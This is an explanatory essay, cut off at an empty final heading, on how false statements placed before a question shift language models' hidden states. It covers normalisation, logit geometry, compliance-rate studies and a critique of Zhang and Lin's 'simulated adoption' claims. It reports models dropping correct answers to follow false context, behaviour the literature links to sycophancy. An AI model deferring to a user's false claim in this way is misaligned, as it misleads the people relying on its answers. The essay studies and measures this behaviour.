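# How conflicting context changes the geometry of hidden representations in language models

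## Hidden states, stored knowledge and conflicting context

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Training on large amounts of text encodes many facts in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge. They allow a model to continue "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" even though the prompt doesn't contain the name. The prompt, or context, is a second source of information. A user's remark or a search result in the prompt affects the answer without changing the weights, and it may contradict the facts they encode.

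A language model processing a prompt computes a hidden state for each token (a piece of the text) at each layer. A hidden state is a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, with a direction and a length (its norm). These vectors change when the prompt includes a sentence that contradicts what the model learned, or when a researcher adds another vector to them directly. Zhang and Lin (2026) begin *Simulated Adoption* with the question that motivates measuring these changes. When a model gives the context's answer instead of the one it learned, has the context erased the learned answer inside the network, or only made the computation bypass it?

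### One question through the network

A language model given the question "What is the capital of Poland?" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits into four tokens. Other models split text differently. Each token then gets a starting vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Gaperon, the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

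The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets a position fetch information from earlier positions, so that the vector over the last token can take up something from "capital" and "Poland". The other part, a feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what is already there. With h for the hidden state, the rule in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reads

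h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the state after layer l, a(l) the output of that layer's attention part and m(l) the output of its MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the view of the transformer that puts this running sum, the residual stream, at the centre. Since the state is a sum, a researcher can take it apart again and work out how much each layer put in.

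Most of the measurements concern the last position in the prompt. In a model that generates text from left to right, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Only the last hidden state can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

To get from the final hidden state to a word, the model holds one more vector for every token in its vocabulary, a row of its output (or unembedding) matrix. The row for "Warsaw" is the answer vector of "Warsaw". A normalisation step brings the hidden state to a standard length. The model then multiplies state and answer vector number by number and adds up the products, which gives the token's score, or logit:

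logit(Warsaw) = n(h) · w(Warsaw)

Here n(h) is the normalised state and w(Warsaw) is the answer vector for Warsaw. If all answer vectors have the same length, the one closest in direction to n(h) gets the highest score. The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities.

### A false sentence before the question

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with a prompt that puts a false sentence before the question: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Yu and colleagues designed the prompt in 2023. The false sentence changes the hidden state at the last position. The displacement, written Δ, is the hidden state with the false sentence minus the hidden state for the question alone.

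An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how to split the displacement. Suppose the bare question gives the state (10, 0) and the false sentence adds Δ = (2, 5). The radial part of Δ, which lies along the original state, has length 2, and the orthogonal part, at right angles to it, has length 5. The new state is (12, 5). Its length has grown from 10 to 13, and its direction has changed by about 23 degrees. The orthogonal part contributes some of the added length, so a longer state is not in itself evidence of a large radial part.

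The displacement also reflects every other difference between the two prompts, including length, which can matter a good deal. Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 29 to 93 per cent. In two newer model families, Qwen3 and Ministral-3, the same filler often lowered that share.

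*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, formalizes the usual definition of a knowledge conflict. It splits the prompt into a context and a query, and defines the model's parametric knowledge as its response to the query alone. A conflict occurs when the context contradicts that response, whether or not the response is true. The definition doesn't cover documents that contradict one another, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*.

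Compliance means, more narrowly, that a model answers correctly without the context but gives the context's false answer with it. Zhang and Lin selected their cases by this rule, keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly in a neutral setting and then got wrong in the way the prompt suggested. Requiring a correct answer first excludes cases where the model had no stored answer for the context to override. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters scored zero when asked who wrote particular books, even without conflicting context, so a false author repeated from the prompt would not count as compliance. But the rule also discards the prompts that a model resisted, and without those it is hard to tell whether a displacement of the hidden states is peculiar to compliance or accompanies any contradiction.

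The same behaviour has other names. *HealthContradict* (2025), which tests models on biomedical questions, calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "vulnerability to misleading context", and much of the literature treats it as a form of sycophancy.

### How often models follow false context

In early experiments, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind, and models often still gave the answer they had learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edited passages were at fault. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence that also mentions the Washington Monument, the mismatch may give the edit away. For their data set, ConflictQA, they instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a conflicting answer. They then measured how often a model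 kept its learned answer, counting only cases in which it chose one of the two. On questions about named people, places and works, when given two passages for the conflicting answer and none for the learned one, GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9 per cent of cases and ChatGPT in 3.7 per cent. With one passage for each answer, the figures rose to 65.4 and 43.0 per cent. The data set includes questions on which the learned answer was wrong, so these figures measure how often models kept their learned answers, right or wrong, rather than how often they complied with false passages.

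*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models with 1,294 questions on subjects from drug dosages to Olympic records. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's error in 60.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3 per cent. Models accepted larger errors less often. GPT-4o, for example, accepted Sevastopol as the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own first answer.

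More recent models do not seem more resistant by default, although differences between the tests limit the comparison. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer in 98 to 99 per cent of cases. However, many of the questions were obscure, and no model could answer more than 62 per cent of them unaided. The closest measure of a compliance rate comes from a variant in which the prompt first reminded the model of its earlier answer. The table gives that rate for the questions each model had answered correctly, alongside the result of a further test with an instruction to disregard the document.

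| Model | Correct without context | Followed the false sentence, on questions answered correctly before | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge (separate sample of 100 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 96.2% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 93.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 56.6% | 50.6% |

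The prompts in the last column still contained the false sentence. The three closed models therefore probably had the stored answer available all along, and the high rates reflect a default of answering from whatever text the user supplies. The instruction had much less effect on DeepSeek and Llama. The exact percentages deserve some caution because this is the work of one independent researcher, most of the questions concern films and books, and the answers were scored by text search.

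Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge does not always preserve its stored answer, either. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave GPT-5.2 this instruction along with full passages. Accuracy was 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with the stored answer, 71.8 per cent when it contradicted the answer implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when it contradicted the answer plausibly. Each question had at least two documented answers, which made the contradicting passage far more credible than a random wrong name. In addition, Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors.

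The wording of the question also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question while keeping the false sentence fixed could change the share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more in the same model. A compliance rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and a geometric result based on a single template has the same limitation.

### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

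*PatchLens* divides the methods into observational ones, which read a state without changing it, and interventional ones, which alter a state and record the effect on the output. Observational methods can show what information a state contains, but an interventional method is needed to show that the model uses that information.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and converts the sum into a probability. A probe can succeed using information that the model does not use in its answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a case in which mechanistic methods did not correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were near-perfect.

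The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output step early. It normalises the state after a middle layer and multiplies it by the answer vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a refinement, the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction for each layer. Fouilhé and colleagues used the plain logit lens to follow the true and the false capital through the layers. In every model family, the two separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

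Activation patching copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run of the model into another. Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025), in *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B two sentences, one naming Paris and one naming Berlin as the capital of France, followed by "Now I will give the correct answer". A second run had "incorrect" in place of "correct". A third repeated the second with one component's output copied over from the first. In each run they took the logit of Paris minus the logit of Berlin, and computed

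effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where "clean" is the first run, "corrupted" the second and "patched" the third. A value of 1 means that the copied piece restored the preference for Paris completely, and 0 that it did nothing.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to hidden states, or rotate them towards, to change a model's behaviour. One common method is to average the states over examples that show the behaviour, subtract the average over examples that do not, and multiply the difference by a chosen strength. The result is a displacement like the one a false sentence causes, except that the researcher chooses its direction and size.

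### Direction or length, integration or imitation

Researchers study two questions about these displacements. The first is whether conflict mainly changes the hidden state's direction or its length. The second is what the movement shows about the answer "London", which the model may give because it has integrated the new information or only because it is imitating its context.

Integration and imitation differ in what the model can do with the information. Suppose that, after the sentence about London, someone asks which river flows through the Polish capital. A model that has integrated the claim answers "the Thames", gives consistent answers when the question is reworded, and keeps to the claim when someone objects. A model that imitates says "London" when asked for the capital but "the Vistula" when asked for the river. There are degrees between the two, and integration isn't necessarily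 better, since it is good for a model to drop a false claim when challenged.

The definition of integration follows *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which measured how deeply a model holds a planted fact. One planted fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Slocum and colleagues checked whether the number appeared in code for a smart oven and affected an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and whether the model still held to it in a debate with a second model. Their framework also includes the criterion that hidden states for the planted fact resemble those for true statements. The definition here omits that criterion, because testing whether geometry reveals integration would be circular if integration were partly defined by geometry. When the prompt supplied the planted facts, the model used them in related tasks but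 often abandoned them under pressure.

Other researchers use "integration" differently. Yang and colleagues measure it by how evenly a summary draws on its sources. Jeripity Venkata uses "competitive integration" to mean a test situation in which a document contradicts the model's own answer. Zhang and Lin contrast genuine integration with mimicry and relate the contrast to geometry. They interpret a rotation of the hidden state as a sign that the model has bypassed the conflict without resolving it. This interpretation is the main point of dispute. Two models' hidden states could rotate by the same angle, yet one model might answer "the Thames" and the other "the Vistula".

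## Why the direction of a hidden state matters more than its length

A language model normalises the final hidden state before it scores the possible answers, so only the state's direction, not its original length, can influence the answer. This limits what researchers can infer from a stable norm. It also means that "dilution" and "rotation" sometimes describe the same change.

### How normalisation removes length

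Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all normalise with RMSNorm, as Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of an older operation, LayerNorm, which both re-centres and rescales a vector. They suspected that the rescaling did the useful work and dropped the re-centring. For a state h made of d numbers,

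RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d) = ‖h‖ / √d

n(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, g is a list of d learned numbers called the gain, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Multiplying h by a positive number c also multiplies RMS(h) by c. The two factors cancel, so n(ch) = n(h). The logits stay the same because the model computes them from n(h).

In practice the cancellation is slightly inexact, because implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses one millionth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports an average state length of about 12 in Llama-3-8B, whose states have 4,096 numbers. At that length, a constant of one millionth changes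 the RMS by about one part in 70,000.

LayerNorm, used in models such as GPT-2, also discards the length of the hidden state. Gupta and colleagues show that it removes the state's component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and then rescales the rest to a fixed length. In six of the seven models they tested, the states were already almost perpendicular to that vector on average, so LayerNorm removed little and acted much like RMSNorm.

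The gain complicates the picture a little. It stretches some coordinates more than others, so the outputs of RMSNorm lie on an ellipsoid and not on a sphere, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. It also turns the vector. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues found an average angle of about 20 degrees between a state and its normalised version at the entrance to the attention part. For the logits there is a simple way round this, since (g ⊙ h) · w equals h · (g ⊙ w). One can multiply the gain into the answer vector once and then forget about it, a step that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls folding. With the gain folded into w, and without the constant factor √d, which Zhang and Lin also leave out, the formula becomes

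logit = (h / ‖h‖) · w

The angle between h and the folded answer vector determines the logit. Zhang and Lin assume folding in their derivation, but when they describe their measurements, they take the answer vector from the model's final linear layer and do not mention the gain. Their measured angles may therefore differ somewhat from those in the formula.

### How a displacement changes a logit

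Let u = h / ‖h‖ be the direction of the original state and L = u · w the logit of some answer. Adding a small displacement Δ changes h · w to h · w + Δ · w. It also changes the length, from ‖h‖ to about ‖h‖ + u · Δ, because the orthogonal part of a small displacement adds almost nothing to the length. The new logit is then about

(h · w + Δ · w) / (‖h‖ + u · Δ)

and subtracting the old logit gives

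change in logit ≈ [Δ · w − (u · Δ) L] / ‖h‖

Zhang and Lin get the same result by differentiating h / ‖h‖. They call Δ · w the semantic alignment term, which measures how far the displacement moves the state along the answer vector. They call the other term, (u · Δ) L, the norm correction, which cancels any change along the answer vector that comes only from a change in the state's length.

If the displacement is purely radial (Δ = ch), both terms equal c‖h‖L and cancel, so the logit doesn't change. If Δ is perpendicular to h, the norm correction is zero and the logit changes by Δ · w / ‖h‖, so the same displacement has less effect on a longer state.

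### An example with three numbers

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The correct answer has the answer vector (1, 0, 0), and the wrong answer has (0, 1, 0). The third number stands for everything else in the state. The state for the bare question is (4, 1, 8), which has length 9. Dividing by this length gives the correct answer a logit of 4/9, or 0.44, and the wrong answer a logit of 1/9, or 0.11. The table compares four ways of changing this state.

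| Change | Length afterwards | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Angle the state turns | Angle between Δ and original state | Angle between Δ and correct answer vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Halve the state, giving (2, 0.5, 4) | 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0° | 180° | 116° |
| Add (0, 6, 0), giving (4, 7, 8) | 11.4 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 32° | 84° | 90° |
| Add (−3, 3, 0), giving (1, 4, 8) | 9 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 27° | 104° | 135° |
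| Add (−4, 0, 0), giving (0, 1, 8) | 8.1 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 26° | 116° | 180° |

Halving the state removes half of its correct component, yet neither logit changes.

Adding (0, 6, 0) to the hidden state flips the answer. The displacement is at right angles to the correct answer vector, so the state's component along that vector stays at 4. The correct logit still falls from 0.44 to 0.35 because the state is now longer and 4 is a smaller fraction of its length. The first-order formula gives a drop of only 0.03, about a third of the true figure, so it is unreliable for large displacements. Zhang and Lin acknowledge this problem and switch to an exact formula for orthogonal displacements.

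The answer flips because the wrong answer's component, 7, is now larger than the correct answer's, 4. The fall in the correct logit does not cause the flip, since normalisation divides both logits by the same length and so cannot change their order. Dilution only brings the scores closer together, which makes the model less certain.

The move to (1, 4, 8) also flips the answer, and it removes three quarters of the correct component while the length stays at exactly 9. Someone who recorded only the norm would see no change. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin take stable norms in two of their three models as a sign that the original truth remains intact inside the state. But a stable norm is equally compatible with the state having lost most of the correct answer's component and gained enough in other directions to keep its length the same.

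Under RMSNorm, subtracting the correct answer's vector is ineffective only when the hidden state is parallel to that vector. Zhang and Lin assume this as an approximation, and conclude that the loss must come from an orthogonal push. In the example, the angle between the two is 64 degrees, and the last row shows that subtracting (4, 0, 0) takes the correct logit to zero. Any state that also carries other information is not exactly parallel to the correct answer's vector, so direct suppression remains possible and only a measurement can rule it out.

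### When dilution and rotation are the same thing

Zhang and Lin propose two competing hypotheses, which are harder to distinguish than they seem. In "manifold dilution", the conflicting context lengthens the state, and normalisation then shrinks the correct answer's share of it. In "orthogonal interference", the context pushes the state at right angles to its original direction.

Take a displacement at right angles to the original state. The old state and the displacement form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new state is the long side. By Pythagoras,

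‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖Δ‖²

so an orthogonal step always lengthens the state. If Δ is also at right angles to the correct answer vector, the correct logit shrinks by the factor

‖h‖ / ‖h + Δ‖ = 1 / √(1 + (‖Δ‖ / ‖h‖)²)

which is the dilution factor in Zhang and Lin's derivation. It is also a short side of the triangle divided by the long side, that is, the cosine of the angle between the old state and the new one. For such a displacement, then, dilution is just a rotation with its effect on the correct logit written in terms of length.

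The norm of a hidden state is a poor way to detect a shift caused by conflicting context. A displacement orthogonal to the state and one fifth as long turns the state by about 11 degrees but lengthens it by only 2 per cent.

For a state to rotate without changing length, the displacement Δ must point slightly backwards relative to the original state h. Setting the old and new lengths equal gives h · Δ = −‖Δ‖² / 2, which is negative whenever the state moves at all. The angle between Δ and h is 90 degrees plus half the angle of the turn. In the example, the state turned by 27 degrees to reach (1, 4, 8), and the displacement made an angle of 104 degrees with the original state. So if a state turns without growing, the displacement was not purely orthogonal, and the state lost some of what it contained before. We cannot tell from the norm alone whether that loss affected the correct answer or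 something irrelevant.

### Three angles that researchers call orthogonal

The word "orthogonal" in this literature covers at least three measurements, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

The angle between Δ and the original state determines whether the state turns or only changes length. This angle is calculated without reference to any answer, so an instruction to reply in French could push the state at right angles to its original direction without affecting which city the model names.

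When Δ is at right angles to the original state, the angle between Δ and an answer vector, together with the relative length of Δ, determines the first-order change in that answer's logit. Otherwise the change also depends on the norm correction, and the angle can mislead. The displacement that halved the state made an angle of 116 degrees with the correct answer vector, which looks like suppression, but it had no effect on the logit. Zhang and Lin can convert fairly easily between this angle and the angle Δ makes with the original state because they assume that the original state is parallel to the correct answer vector. Without that assumption the two angles can differ, as they do in the table.

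The third measurement compares truth vectors with and without a given context. A truth vector is the difference between the hidden states for a true and a false completion of a statement. The angle between the two vectors shows whether the context has changed the direction that separates true from false. Suppose the true completion has the state (4, 1, 8) and the false one (1, 1, 8), so the truth vector is (3, 0, 0). A context that adds (0, 6, 0) to both states turns each by more than 30 degrees but leaves the truth vector unchanged. If the context adds (0, 6, 0) only to the false completion's state, the truth vector becomes (3, −6, 0), which is a turn of 63 degrees. The truth vector therefore changes only if the context shifts the two states differently.

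Zhang and Lin treat some of these as the same when they cite *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025) as agreeing with their result. That title refers to truth directions on different tasks, while Zhang and Lin's result is about a displacement and a single answer vector.

### Whether the angles mean anything

The angle between two vectors depends on the choice of inner product, which defines length and perpendicularity. The usual choice is the dot product, which also gives the logits. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue that training gives no reason to prefer it, because training affects a model only through its output probabilities. If we stretch all the answer vectors in some direction and squeeze the normalised states in that direction by the same factor, the logits and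 probabilities stay the same, but the angles between the answer vectors change.

Adding one fixed vector to every answer vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount. In the example, adding (0, 0, 1) to both answer vectors raises both logits for the original state by 8/9, so the gap between them stays the same. But the angle between the displacement (−3, 3, 0) and the correct answer vector drops from 135 to 120 degrees. An angle to one answer vector therefore depends partly on where training happened to place the whole set. The product of Δ with the difference between the correct and wrong answer vectors is unaffected by such a shift, and it is closer to what decides the answer.

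*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues more generally that a displacement and an answer vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of d numbers. If new coordinates turn every state h into Ah, a displacement is also multiplied by A, while an answer vector, which is used to read the state, is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. Their dot product stays the same, but their cosine generally changes. The paper considers it legitimate to compare them by cosine once the researcher states which inner product is in use.

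Park and colleagues propose replacing the usual inner product with one that puts concepts at right angles when they can vary independently, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to can. They estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the answer vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense, such as pairs of related verb forms. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges this kind of evidence. It applies the corresponding transformation to made-up categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and they also come out nearly orthogonal. So do words for joy and sadness, which might be expected to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained answer vectors give the same pattern. The transformation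 spreads vectors apart whatever they mean, so near-orthogonality after it is weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts in any particular way.

I think the objection about inner products is most serious for angles between displacements and answer vectors.

The angle between a displacement and its own original state is better justified, because RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean length, so Euclidean geometry has a definite role in the computation. Park and colleagues start from the vector after the final normalisation and do not cover intermediate layers.

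### What to expect by chance

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are normally nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* includes the standard derivation. The cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so most random pairs are within two degrees of 90. A displacement can therefore be roughly orthogonal to an answer vector without any special mechanism.

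Zhang and Lin compare their cosines with −1, the value for a displacement that points exactly away from the correct answer, but almost any displacement would have a cosine different from −1. Comparing them with the cosines expected by chance is a stricter test and can lead to a different conclusion. With 4,096 evenly used dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below the chance average of zero, even though it looks close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Its effect also need not be small. A displacement of length 30 with a cosine of −0.1 to an answer vector of length 1 reduces the state's component along that vector by 3 units, as much as the correct answer lost in the move to (1, 4, 8).

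Hidden states do not point evenly in all directions, which can make the cosine between them misleading. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine between the states of randomly chosen words in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would have been zero if the states had pointed evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This clustering in a narrow cone is called anisotropy. In Ethayarajh's example, if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two states of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than those of unrelated words, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters. He therefore measured the average for random words in each layer and subtracted it from that layer's similarity scores.

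Anisotropy also affects displacements. Subtracting one state from another cancels any component that all states share, so Δ need not lie in the cone, although the original state does. In a layer where all states point in nearly the same direction, the radial part of Δ therefore mostly measures movement along that common direction and has little to do with Warsaw or London.

The spread of cosines expected by chance also changes. If displacements varied evenly over only 100 directions, and the answer vector lay in the space they span, random cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.016, and a cosine of −0.1 would be unremarkable. The formula 1/√d is therefore only a starting point. A more reliable baseline is the set of cosines between the same answer vector and the displacements that unrelated or agreeing sentences cause at the same layer.

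### Why length still matters between layers

Rescaling a hidden state halfway through the network can change the model's answer, although rescaling the final state does not. Each layer computes its update from a normalised copy of the state, so the update does not depend on the state's length. The layer then adds the update to the unnormalised state, so the same update changes the direction of a longer state less.

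Suppose the state after a middle layer is (4, 1, 8), and the next layer adds (0, 4, 0). The result is (4, 5, 8), and the wrong answer leads. If we double the middle state first, the next layer reads the same normalised copy and adds the same (0, 4, 0), but the result is (8, 6, 16), and the correct answer leads. Doubling kept the direction of the middle state the same but halved the size of the update relative to that state.

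Hidden states in real models vary widely in length. They tend to grow from layer to layer as the updates accumulate, and in Llama-3-8B, where the average length was about 12, Gupta and colleagues recorded a maximum of 549. A displacement of length 6 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 12 by 27 degrees, but one of length 549 by less than one degree. Vu and Nguyen give this as a reason why the strength of a steering vector needs separate tuning for each layer. For the same reason, the length of the displacement from a false sentence means little unless it is divided by the length of the state it acts on.

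## How a contradicting prompt or a forced wrong answer shifts the hidden state

Two studies from 2026 measured displacements of this kind in real models. Zhang and Lin put false claims before questions and examined the trials in which a model no longer gave a correct answer. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended a right or a wrong answer to each question and compared the two resulting states. In both studies the output changed a great deal while vector lengths hardly differed, which is good evidence that the change in output comes mostly from direction. The evidence is much weaker for the larger claims that a model whose answer follows a false context only simulates belief, or that a model given a wrong answer rejects it.

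### Three models that gave up a correct answer

Zhang and Lin tested three open models, Qwen-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They drew 150 questions at random from each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests of academic and professional knowledge, and combined them with false contexts that presented a wrong answer as a fact or as the preferred view. This made 1,500 trials, five per question. They kept only cases of compliance, in which the context made the model switch from the correct answer to the false one.

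For each of these trials, they computed Δ at the prompt's last position in every layer and compared it with the correct answer's vector. They also tracked the correct answer's logit across layers. In all three models, the false context made that logit drop sharply, mostly in the last fifth of the layers and often from clearly positive to around zero or below.

Zhang and Lin expected dilution to make the old length divided by the new one well below 1. They expected orthogonal interference to give a cosine near 0 between Δ and the correct answer vector, and direct suppression to give a cosine of −1. The table gives their averages and the R² from regressing the logit drop on the cosine. This R² is the share of the variation in the logit drop that a straight-line relation with the cosine accounts for.

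| Model | Old length ÷ new length | Change in length | Cosine of Δ with correct answer vector | The same as an angle | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | 2.2% longer | −0.060 | 93° | no figure in the text |
| Qwen-4B | about 1.01 | 1% shorter | −0.115 | 97° | 0.90 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | 6% shorter | −0.146 | 98° | 0.87 |

Zhang and Lin conclude that the hidden state rotates when a model complies with the context. They argue that the context pushes the state sideways, past the correct answer, and that the model bypasses its learned knowledge without losing it. They therefore describe the model's adoption of the context's answer as simulated and compare it to role-playing. They also expect this adoption to be fragile, so that a small change in a retrieved document could make the model "snap back" to the answer it learned in training.

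### What the stable lengths imply

Only Llama's hidden states grew longer, and the 2.2 per cent increase has a tiny effect: dividing by the longer state lowers a logit of 10 to 9.8. Zhang and Lin count this as significant dilution, which may be true only in the statistical sense. GLM's states became shorter, which would raise a logit of 10 to 10.6. Dilution explains almost none of the collapse in any of the three models, so the case against dilution is stronger than the paper claims.

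If the hidden state's length hardly changed and the correct answer's logit fell to around zero, then the state's component along the correct answer vector must also have fallen to around zero. The paper's conclusion overlooks this consequence of rejecting dilution. A stable length alone wouldn't show whether that component survived, but together with the collapsed logits it suggests that the state lost most of the information the output step uses to produce the correct answer.

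The negative logits also suggest that the hidden state moves partly in the direction opposite the correct answer vector. A displacement at right angles to that vector can shrink a positive logit but can't change its sign. To make the logit negative, the displacement must more than cancel the hidden state's original component along the vector.

This doesn't show that the context erased the learned answer, for two reasons. First, the false context may have lowered the logits of all the options by the same amount, which would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Zhang and Lin tracked only the correct answer's logit, so their data can't rule this out. Second, the hidden state might still hold the learned answer in directions orthogonal to the answer vector. A probe might find it there, but they didn't train one.

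Llama's hidden states became slightly longer, which would fit a push at right angles to the original state and about a fifth as long. In Qwen and GLM, the states became slightly shorter on average, so the typical push must have pointed partly against the original state's direction.

Zhang and Lin also infer from the norms that Qwen and GLM adopted the false claims with high confidence. They describe Qwen as in a low-entropy state, meaning that it concentrated its probability on few tokens. The norm of the final state cannot show this, since it has no effect on the probabilities. None of the quantities they analyze (the norm ratio, the cosine and the correct answer's logit) measures entropy.

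### Why a small cosine is compatible with suppression

A cosine of −1 would require the false context to remove the correct answer and change nothing else. Even a clean swap of one answer for another would not produce it. If Δ removes 3 units along the correct answer vector and adds 3 along the wrong one, and the two vectors are at right angles, the cosine between Δ and the correct answer vector is −0.71. A context sentence also changes much that is unrelated to either answer, such as the tone and length of the prompt. If these changes add 25.7 units at right angles to both answer vectors, the cosine becomes −0.115, which is Qwen's average, even though the swap is the same.

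How much of the correct answer remains in the state depends on the length of Δ relative to the state and the size of the correct component at the start. Zhang and Lin do not report either quantity. The next table shows two invented cases with a state of length 100, an answer vector of length 1, and a cosine of −0.115. In both cases, the state's length does not change.

| Invented case | Correct component before | Length of Δ | Removed | Correct component after |
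|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small push, large component | 60 | 20 | 2.3 | 57.7 |
| Large push, small component | 10 | 80 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

The bypass account needs something like the first case. The reported collapse of the logits looks more like the second.

The average cosines are several times larger in magnitude than the spread expected by chance. Qwen's published configuration file for Qwen3-4B lists a hidden size of 2,560, so cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.020. Qwen's average of −0.115 is nearly six times that in magnitude. At a width of 4,096, which is usual for models of about this size and matches Llama-3-8B, Llama's average would be almost four times the chance spread and GLM's more than nine times. Real displacements do not spread evenly over all directions, so these multiples probably overstate how far the averages are from chance.

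Zhang and Lin kept only trials in which the wrong answer had overtaken the correct one. Displacements selected this way are likely to lean away from the correct answer vector, whatever mechanism produced them. Comparing them with displacements from trials in which the model resisted the false context would show how much of the lean comes from the selection.

The averages for GLM also conflict with the assumption in the paper's derivation that the original state points along the correct answer vector. If it did, Δ would make the same angle of about 98 degrees with the state as with the answer vector. A displacement at that angle can shorten a state by at most about 1 per cent, because beyond a certain length it starts to lengthen the state again. GLM's states shrank by nearly 6 per cent. The individual values may vary widely around the averages, and the two figures may not cover the same layers,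 but Zhang and Lin describe the cosines as tightly clustered. More likely, GLM's original states were not close to parallel with the answer vector, in which case an angle to that vector doesn't reliably show how far the state turned.

### What the regression adds

The regression that Zhang and Lin present as the link between geometry and behaviour relates the cosine to the logit drop, and both come from the same displacement Δ and the same answer vector. By the first-order formula, they are proportional when Δ is at right angles to the original state and the lengths of Δ and the state stay fixed. If those lengths vary little from trial to trial, plotting the drop against the cosine must give nearly a straight line, and an R² of 0.90 is mostly a sign of that small variation. The relation would hold equally well whether the model integrated the new claim or only repeated it.

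In the regression, the cosine predicts the drop, which is one piece of evidence against a pure bypass. If every push were at right angles to the correct answer vector, the cosines would all be zero apart from noise, and the drop would depend on the length of the push. Assuming the slope has the sign the formula requires, the drop was largest in the trials where Δ pointed most directly against the correct answer vector. Partial suppression would produce this pattern.

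### The wrong answer's vector

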